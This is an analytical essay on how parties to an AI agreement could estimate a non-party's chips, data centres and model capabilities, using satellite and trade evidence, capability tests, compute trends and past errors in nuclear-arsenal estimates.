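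Both companies have a product to sell. The physics is simple, but SynMax already knew it was looking at a data centre. A and B can infer from a warm roof that something in the building uses a lot of power, but the building could be a bakery. Thermal images are more useful for monitoring a suspected site than for finding one, because they can show roughly when C switched the site on. Aircraft see more detail than satellites and can look at a building from the side, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to have the same difficulty with small sites, since they too see only the outside. C can also refuse to let drones and other aircraft into its airspace.

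### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, whereas an AI data centre uses a large and steady amount around the clock. An electricity company would notice a customer that drew 10 MW all day and night, but it would also have other customers like that, including smelters, paper mills and chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine has enough power capacity for about 75,000 H100s.

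At 1 MW, similar customers also include cold-storage warehouses and large hotels, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of them in the United States alone. Electricity records are therefore a poor way to find a small site. C's electricity companies also hold these records, so C can refuse to hand them over, and an operator that generates its own power may not appear in them.

### Trade records and informants

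Satellites are less useful for finding smaller buildings, but investigators can use sales records to identify the buyer of a single chip. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with company data and trade data from Southeast Asia. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

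No satellite could have detected 56 chips. But the records identify a buyer, who may keep the chips somewhere else, and these finds are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers are thought to have brought in. C could also stop publishing its own institutions' purchases. It doesn't control Malaysia's customs data, so foreign records are probably more dependable.

People who build or run a site can reveal things that images don't show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, since they can test many kinds of claim and have strong precedents. These methods work better for large sites, which employ more people, and in A or B, where the agreement could protect employees who report a breach. An employee in C has no breach to report, and C may treat anyone who tells foreigners about a data centre as a spy. A and B can offer money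 or asylum, but they would need C's consent to interview its staff on its territory.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that intercepting signals adds little, because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building. Sensors that detect vibration or noise can help confirm a suspected site, even one underground, but somebody has to place them nearby.

Without C's cooperation, A and B can rely on satellites, other countries' trade records, whatever C has made public, and informants. C can refuse to allow overflights and inspections or to share its electricity records.

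### False alarms

When hidden data centres are rare, even a highly accurate search method can flag mostly ordinary buildings. Suppose C has a million buildings that could hide a data centre, and 20 of them do. A and B run images of every building through a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary buildings, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the classifier also finds 18 of the 20 hidden data centres, fewer than 2% of the buildings it flags contain one.

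In A or B, an inspector could visit all 1,018 buildings. In C, analysts have to examine each one from a distance, which would take one person about 20 years at a week per building.

A second method reduces the work, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose it finds 80% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. A and B can investigate only the buildings that both methods flag, or every building that either of them flags. (All the numbers here are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

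| Rule | False alarms | Hidden sites found, of 20 | Share of flagged buildings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method alone | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Both methods flag the building | 10 | 14 | 59% |
| Either method flags the building | 11,000 | nearly 20 | 0.2% |

If both methods have to agree, false alarms fall from 1,000 to 10, but A and B miss four more hidden sites. If they accept an alarm from either method, they miss almost none but have to check 11,000 buildings. The better rule depends on whether they fear missing a site more than making a wrong accusation.

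The improvement also depends on the two methods being independent. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and electricity records independent, but some of the buildings they give as examples could be mistaken for data centres by both methods. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have chillers that look like a small data centre's, and they also use power around the clock. If the second method also wrongly flags a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 200 of them remain instead of 10, and only about one flagged building in fifteen is a data centre. Trade records would make a better second method, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets don't buy AI chips, and because C can't withhold records that other countries keep.

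### Sites that C hides on purpose

All these figures are for data centres that C does not hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if C hides its data centres, A and B cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide but don't exclude it, and they describe the whole question as under-investigated.

They use production figures to set an upper limit on how many chips a hidden site could hold. They expect that investigators could trace most of the chips whose owners are still unidentified, which would leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide. This limit is too loose to be reassuring, because at the speed assumed earlier, a million H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP, the most lenient of the proposed caps, in 29 days.

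This uncertainty matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose A and B think there is a 20% chance that C has a hidden site of 50,000 chips, and they search without finding one. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting such a site, the chance that it exists falls to 2.4%. If C's efforts to hide it cut the detection rate to 30%, the chance that it exists only falls to 15%. A and B can measure how well their method finds ordinary data centres by testing it at home, as Clymer did. It is much harder to measure how well it finds hidden ones, because they never learn about the sites it misses. They could have one team hide a mock site from another, but the result would only apply to C if C hid its sites in similar ways.

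### Buildings or chips

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings but trust the chip records more, partly because they think chips are closer to what an agreement would limit. A brief by the UN's scientific advisory board, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), also treats control over the movement of AI hardware as one of the most promising routes to verification.

Koopmanschap and Barten put more weight on the search. They argue that if undeclared sites stay hidden, the parties monitor only the chips that owners choose to show. But they think chip tracking would make the search much easier. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the parties only have to search once, when the agreement starts. Because progress on detection may be harder to make, they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it.

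The two views are easy to reconcile for A and B, because inspectors count the chips at the start, the parties track every new one, and a search finds what the owners did not declare. C allows no initial count, and tracking chips without its consent would miss some of them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates show that chips have kept reaching China despite years of export controls. Searching without C's consent would also miss some data centres, so A and B would have to check the results of tracking and searching against each other.

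Suppose A and B estimate from trade records that C has 100,000 chips, and estimate that the data centres they have found hold 80,000. The gap of 20,000 would be weak evidence of hidden chips, because the estimate for the known sites is so uncertain. When Epoch AI estimates a site's cooling capacity from its equipment, the result can be off by a factor of two in either direction, according to the passage that 404 Media quotes. The known sites could therefore hold anywhere from 40,000 to 160,000 chips. Errors at different sites would partly cancel out, but an error in the cooling model itself would affect them all. If the estimate from trade records were 300,000 chips, even the highest estimate for the known sites would leave 140,000 unaccounted for, and A and B would have good reason to keep looking.

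### Training spread over many sites

A search for large buildings assumes that a large training run needs one. Developers normally prefer to train in a single building because chips exchange a great deal of data during training and connections are fastest within a building. But an operator that wants to stay hidden may accept slower training across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and that a ban on large runs would encourage this. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, a 5,000-chip site would be too small to detect in satellite images.

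In a more extreme case, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The draft also covers chips linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, a speed that almost no home or office connection reaches. The drafters chose this threshold because developers generally regard slower connections as impractical for training.

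MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the draft agreement left a loophole by exempting small groups of chips from registration. A MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. Its results suggested that many small, unregistered groups of chips could train a large model together over the internet. The draft already banned such training, but the ban is hard to enforce against groups that are each too small to require registration.

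MIRI's remedy is to also require registration of any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and force the operator to use five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator and can't be tested on a real network because none of that size exists.

Splitting up the chips makes each site harder to find but gives A and B more sites to find. Suppose C divides 100,000 chips among 20 sites, each with a 5% chance of exposure in a year. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If C instead uses 6,250 sites of 16 chips, each with only a 0.1% chance of exposure, that chance rises to 99.8%. MIRI similarly expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it impossible to guarantee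 that no technician would talk.

Finding one site doesn't expose the rest of the network, though. In the first case, A and B would find 5,000 chips and still not know about the other 95,000. MIRI hopes that inspectors could follow evidence from one site to the others, and that the parties would have brought nearly all chips under monitoring at the start. Both would require C's consent. C has no limits to evade, so it would accept slower training only if it wanted to keep A and B from learning how many chips it has.

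### How long a large project could stay hidden

The most detailed published attempt to model a covert project is in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to put their AI chips into data centres that both can monitor. The group then asks what China could hold back.

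It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open questions, quoted that estimate and put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the two governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

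The decade depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, rapid AI progress takes six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio applies to each further tenfold cut, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need about 26 years to make the progress that a project with all of it would make in one. The low and high ends of the range give about 10 and 45 years. The group did not make this extrapolation itself, and it does not account for methods that the hidden project copies from others. The group expects such copying, so its plan restricts improvements in methods more tightly than growth in computing power.

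The scenario also gives a covert project a less than 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain from cheating without winning, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime. The objection seems right, and it also applies to C, which could gain leverage from hidden chips even if it never trained a dangerous system on them. The AI Futures Project reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

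These figures are for a state that joins an agreement and cheats. It has to divert chips from a system that tracks them, then work with the few it keeps. C can buy chips openly until suppliers stop selling them, so it could start with a far larger share. The figures also give only the likelihood that a project would stay hidden long enough, not how long it would stay hidden.

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be discovered. If A and B have a 20% chance of discovering a project in any given year, it has about an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years. That risk of discovery might deter a cheat who needs a decade. But 100,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in 290 days, and with the same yearly chance of discovery, C would have about an 84% chance of finishing that run before A or B found the site.

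## Judging what a non-party's AI systems can do

Even if A and B found all of C's chips, they would not know whether C had exceeded a capability cap, because two developers with the same chips can build systems of very different ability. To judge C's systems, A and B can test the models C's companies have released, gather intelligence on models that nobody outside C has used, or estimate what C could build with its computing power.

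### Testing released models

A and B can test a model without C's consent if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so outsiders know a good deal about their models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only over the internet, if at all.

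CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on its own cloud servers and compared it with American models on cyber tasks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school testing that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

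chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fitted the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

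CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of about two months. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, close to GPT-5.5, but only 44% on a software test that CAISI keeps private, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. CAISI had also committed to its set of tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

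A figure such as "eight months behind" measures time rather than the difference in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time between a model's release and the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. By that measure, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. It scored 51 on the index used, level with an earlier closed model, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

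### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. It has since published narrower comparisons, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released in December 2025 overall and in February 2026 on cyber tasks. That month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared open and closed models on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

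| Evaluator and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | open and closed models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
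| Epoch AI, September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two results from May differ by a factor of two, perhaps because of the tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost that factor. The two figures also don't measure quite the same thing, because CAISI tested a single Chinese model, while Epoch AI averaged over the best open-weight models of several months.

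AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it. The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

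AISI also warns that its results give no information about other capabilities. If the cap were on helping to design a pathogen, for example, A and B could not use any of the lags in the table to judge how close C was. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

It's also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's tests showed a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and a narrower one by July 2026. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that in October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. In late November, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the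 lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese firms' access to rented chips and American developers make their models harder to copy.

The 3% is a difference in scores and can't be converted into months. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition in CAISI's tests, although GPT-5.5 was far ahead overall. Four to eight months fairly summarizes the overall and cyber results for 2026, but applies only to models that their developers chose to release.

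### Why a released model gives only a lower bound

If a model from C passes a test that its developers could not have prepared it for, C has at least that much capability. It may have more, most obviously because developers finish models before releasing them. Suppose C's measured lag behind A is eight months, but C's developer held its model back for five months and A's developer held the matching model back for two. The real lag is then 8 − 5 + 2, or five months. A and B can find out how long their own companies wait, but they have to guess how long C's developer waited.

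The guess would get harder once an agreement was in force. Chinese companies currently publish strong models to win customers and prestige. If A and B based their decisions on published models, C could hide its progress by telling its companies to keep their best models private or to publish weaker versions.

Testers can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities. GLM-5.2's scores in mathematics were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to optimise their performance. C can also train a published model further, so even a perfect test covers only the version that A and B downloaded.

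Closed models are harder to test. CAISI measured the capabilities of the leading American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, so that the models would refuse fewer tasks. C's companies have no reason to offer A and B the same access. They could block the testers, and the testers could mistake a model's refusal for a lack of ability.

An open-weight release creates a different problem if the model exceeds the cap. AISI points out that nobody can recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them. A and B would know what C had, but any other state or group that downloaded the model could use it.

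### Intelligence on unreleased models

Of the three routes, only intelligence could reveal a particular unreleased model. An employee might describe its test results, or an agency might intercept them. If an agency obtained the weights, A and B could run the model themselves. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the administration's AI plan directs CAISI to assess the capabilities of adversaries' AI systems.

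Less dramatic evidence can suggest when a model is coming. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and equipment movements can together reveal a laboratory's development schedule, especially when combined with data from an agreement's own monitoring. C wouldn't supply that monitoring data, but A and B could collect some of the other evidence. News reports also help. For example, Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

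But A and B could know that a large training run ended in March without knowing how well the resulting model performs. Even the developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and an informant may have seen only the favourable results. If the agencies find nothing, that is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, for the same reason as in a search for hidden data centres. Outsiders can't check how often the agencies' assessments are right, because the agencies keep them secret.

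### Inferring capability from compute

A and B could instead estimate the most computation C could have put into one model, and then what the best known methods would achieve with it. This gives a rough upper bound on the capability of C's models, including any it has never shown anyone. The bound fails if C has better methods than A and B know about, or if C builds on someone else's model.

Epoch AI's data show how rough the bound would be. The table compares Epoch's estimates of training computation with the models' scores on Epoch's index.

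| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost the same, but Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation to train. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have banned GPT-4 and allowed Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that scores 22 points higher.

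### How a compute threshold decays

Much of the difference between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 comes from better methods, or algorithmic progress. One common estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Another estimate is a factor of about 6, with a very wide range. Estimates for catching up, or matching a level another developer has already reached, range from 16 to 60.

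If the yearly factor is g, then after t years a run of 10^25 FLOP is worth as much as a run of 10^25 × g^t FLOP with the original methods. After two years:

| Yearly factor | What 10^25 FLOP is worth | FLOP needed for the original capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, A and B would have to cut their limit to about a ninth after two years to keep the permitted capability constant. At a factor of 6, they would have to cut it to a thirty-sixth. If they left the limit at 10^25 FLOP, then in about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one, it would permit what 10^27 FLOP permits today. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the necessary computation falls, more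 actors can break an agreement, and enforcement costs more.

The factors of 16 and 60 in the two lower rows apply only while C is catching up with the best model in the world. If A and B stop at their cap, C's rate of progress beyond existing models would be closer to 3 or 6. But the best existing models already took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Under a cap that low, C could quickly reach the level of those models and would slow down only then.

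Comparing a single pair of models is a poor way to estimate the rate. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an eighth of the computation. At that pace, the computation needed would fall by a factor of more than 4,000 in a year, which is implausible as a lasting trend. The estimates also come from years when developers had more and more chips for experiments. A cap might slow the search for better methods in A and B, but perhaps not in C.

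### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. It weakens the link between compute and capability because the developer of the larger model has already done most of the computation. If a non-party distils a model from one developed elsewhere, an estimate of the new model's capability based on the non-party's chips will be too low.

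In September 2026, the US government accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying American models in this way, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It had made a similar accusation in April. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. There is therefore no agreement on how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

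A distilled model may also do better on ordinary tests than on the hardest tasks. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation. If that's right, A and B could overestimate C's systems if they looked only at general scores. A cap that stopped A and B from building stronger models would also stop C from distilling stronger models of theirs.

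Developers can also improve results by using more computation when they run a finished model. They can let it reason longer before answering, or have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. Daley argues that this can add new capabilities without a new training run, so a cap on training would miss it. The extra computation need not be expensive. At the prices AISI used, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so C could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

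More computation doesn't always close a gap between models. When AISI raised the limit on text per task twentyfold for its short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before. A and B should still treat any test result as specific to the amount of computation used, because C may be willing to use more.

Training has also changed. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026, while the initial training run's share would fall from 67% to 7%. An estimate that counts only the initial run would therefore miss most of the computation that now goes into building a model.

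### Measuring capability or only the lead

Since C's capability is hard to establish, A and B could settle for measuring how far ahead of C they are. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. On this view, A and B need to agree only on how many months of their lead they can give up, not on what level of capability is dangerous. Measuring a lead also removes some errors, because a test that is too easy is too easy for both sides.

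When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a bigger lead is always better. She argues that fear of losing to China drives this preference more than measurements of the lead do. If she is right, evidence that the lead is eight months instead of four would not make the United States much more willing to slow down.

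The measure also works only while C is behind, because C's lag is the time since a closed model first matched C's best model. If A and B stopped at their cap with an eight-month lead and C continued at its previous speed, C would catch up in about eight months, and there would then be no earlier model to compare it with. A and B could use the lead to estimate roughly how much time they had, but the measure would stop working just when C became most dangerous.

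A and B would then need fixed tests, such as whether a model can complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack. If a model released by C passed, they would know that C had exceeded a cap set at that level. If every released model failed, A and B still couldn't prove that C was below the cap, because they would know little about its unreleased models.

Tests also come late, because C may have copied a model before anyone tests it. Daley defends monitoring training compute mainly for this reason. He accepts that compute is only a warning indicator, but a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and these can leave evidence before the model is finished.

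## How much error an agreement can bear

A and B now have estimated ranges for C's chips, data centres and models. To decide whether they can accept the cap, they need to know how wrong such estimates tend to be and how large an error would be dangerous. Estimates of AI chips have hardly any track record yet. Estimates of nuclear weapons go back decades, and in some cases outsiders later learned the true figure or something closer to it.

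### Past estimates and later figures

| Quantity | Estimate | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range missiles on launchers in mid-1961, forecast in early 1960 | 140–200 | 4 | 35 to 50 times too high |
| The same, estimated in June 1961 | 50–100 | 4 | 12 to 25 times too high |
| Soviet long-range missiles on launchers in mid-1963, forecast in early 1960 | 350–450 | 91 | 4 to 5 times too high |
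| Soviet warheads at their peak in 1986 | about 33,000 | 45,000 | 1.4 times too low |
| Russian highly enriched uranium in 1993 | 500–600 tonnes | at least 1,250 tonnes | at least 2 times too low |
| Chinese warheads in 1994, forecast in 1984 | 818 | 200–300 | 3 to 4 times too high |
| Chinese warheads in 2020, forecast in 1999 | over 460 | low 200s | about 2 times too high |
| Chinese warheads in 2011, highest claim | 3,000 | about 240 | about 12 times too high |

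The first three rows come from the "missile gap", the American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecasts with the numbers that analysts established later. According to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, all the intelligence agencies thought in early 1960 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 missiles by mid-1961. But even the Army and Navy, the most sceptical, only chose the low end of the range. In June 1961 most agencies still put the current number at 50 to 100, so looking too far ahead was not the only problem.

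The agencies could follow Soviet test flights, so they knew that the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, worked. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few. The SS-6 was cumbersome, its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long, and a better model was on the way. The agencies assumed large-scale deployment, and based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this assumption by announcing in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had begun, which CIA analysts that year treated as fact. An analyst who counted every advanced wafer at SMIC as an AI chip would be making the same mistake the agencies made about factory output.

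There was evidence against the forecast. By April 1960 analysts had looked at about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, at the test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile research branch, worked out that a programme of the expected size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence. This was hard to refute because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

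Satellite photographs and a spy settled the question. The first usable satellite pictures of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960, and in 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the U.S. State Department reprinted. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force disagreed again and forecast about 250.

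The new evidence also supported the agencies' earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The same analysts were therefore about right on one of the country's weapons and wrong by a factor of more than ten on another. A and B can't assume that their estimate of C's chip imports is accurate just because their estimate of its chip production was accurate.

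Western estimates of Soviet warheads and uranium, by contrast, were too low. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, gave figures that surprised Western analysts. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported that the arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than generally believed. The United States had already agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russia's highly enriched uranium, apparently thinking that this was most of the stockpile. Mikhailov confirmed in *A view from the top*, an interview with a trade journal, that the purchase covered only 30 to 40 per cent.

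These later figures come from a minister who was negotiating the uranium sale at the time. Nobody outside Russia had counted the warheads or weighed the uranium. De Andreis and Calogero wrote in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (1995) that the exact number of warheads was still secret. The estimates they thought most reliable gave 32,000 for mid-1993, but the US Defense Department said "about 25 000" in September 1994. Dismantling may explain some of the difference. The accounts don't explain why outsiders had underestimated the uranium. One likely reason is that enrichment gives off no gas like krypton-85, so outsiders had to estimate the amount from plant capacity.

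### The range of estimates for China

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so the later figures in the last three rows of the table are estimates too. The US Defense Intelligence Agency made the 1984 and 1999 forecasts. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen describes American projections of Chinese missile warheads as generally "too much too soon".

The claim of 3,000 warheads came from a Georgetown University project on China's military tunnels, led by Phillip Karber. Kristensen put the arsenal at about 240. He calculated that 3,000 warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium, while China had about 1.8 tonnes. Jeffrey Lewis made a similar calculation in *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) and got a likely maximum of 375 warheads, or 700 at the very most.

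Lewis and a colleague, Gregory Kulacki, also traced the source of Karber's figures for warheads and nuclear material. Karber had taken them from Chinese blog posts, which repeated an essay copied from an anonymous post on a 1995 internet discussion board. That post elaborated on another reader's loose summary of a Hong Kong magazine article, which seems to have taken its numbers from an American's 1986 article in the journal *Navy International*. Karber stopped at the blogs, where the figures looked like Chinese information, possibly from a leaked military document.

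Like Karber, Victor Yesin, a retired Russian missile commander, gave a high estimate of 1,600 to 1,800 Chinese warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* reported that the head of the US Strategic Command rejected such numbers.

The critics seem to have been right about the size of the stock, but less so about its future. Kristensen also wrote that no vast expansion was in sight, but *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) now estimates about 620 warheads, two and a half times the earlier estimate. The estimate of China's plutonium, which limits how many warheads it can build, has risen too. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, the source of Kristensen's 1.8 tonnes, gave 2.9 tonnes in 2023, although the Pentagon believed that China had made no large quantities for its weapons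 since the early 1990s.

The Pentagon also puts China's arsenal in the "low 600s", but this confirms less than it appears to. Kristensen and colleagues warn that published estimates often build on one another without the reader knowing. They can get above 600 from the forces they can observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. Some analysts think the true number could be much higher. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) cites one estimate that China has material for 3,878 warheads and another that it has plutonium for 860 to 1,300. These are estimates of what China could build, though, and states usually keep some material in reserve.

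A and B shouldn't take a general error rate from this record, because these cases are famous partly for how wrong the estimates were. The record may also contain too few underestimates. A satellite photograph of an empty field can expose an overestimate, but an underestimate may stay hidden until the owner discloses more, as Mikhailov did, or until a war, as with Japan's battleships.

The direction of the error matters. A and B may give up a cap they could have kept if they overestimate C's capacity, or keep a cap that C can defeat if they underestimate it.

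### The tolerable unknown

The tolerable unknown is the largest hidden capacity that could not produce a dangerous result before A and B had time to respond. If the danger is a training run of a certain size, it is:

tolerable unknown = run size / (useful FLOP per second per chip × response time)

The response time includes noticing the build-up, agreeing on what it is and acting on it. Suppose that takes 180 days, or 15.6 million seconds. A chip that does 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the speed assumed earlier for an H100, completes 6.2 x 10^21 FLOP in that time. C would therefore need about 160,000 chips to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP before A and B had acted.

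The same calculation gives 1,600 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 160 for 10^24. The next table gives the results for other response times, in H100-equivalents.

| Response time | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 180 days | 160 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 1 year | 79 | 790 | 79,000 |
| 4 years | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |

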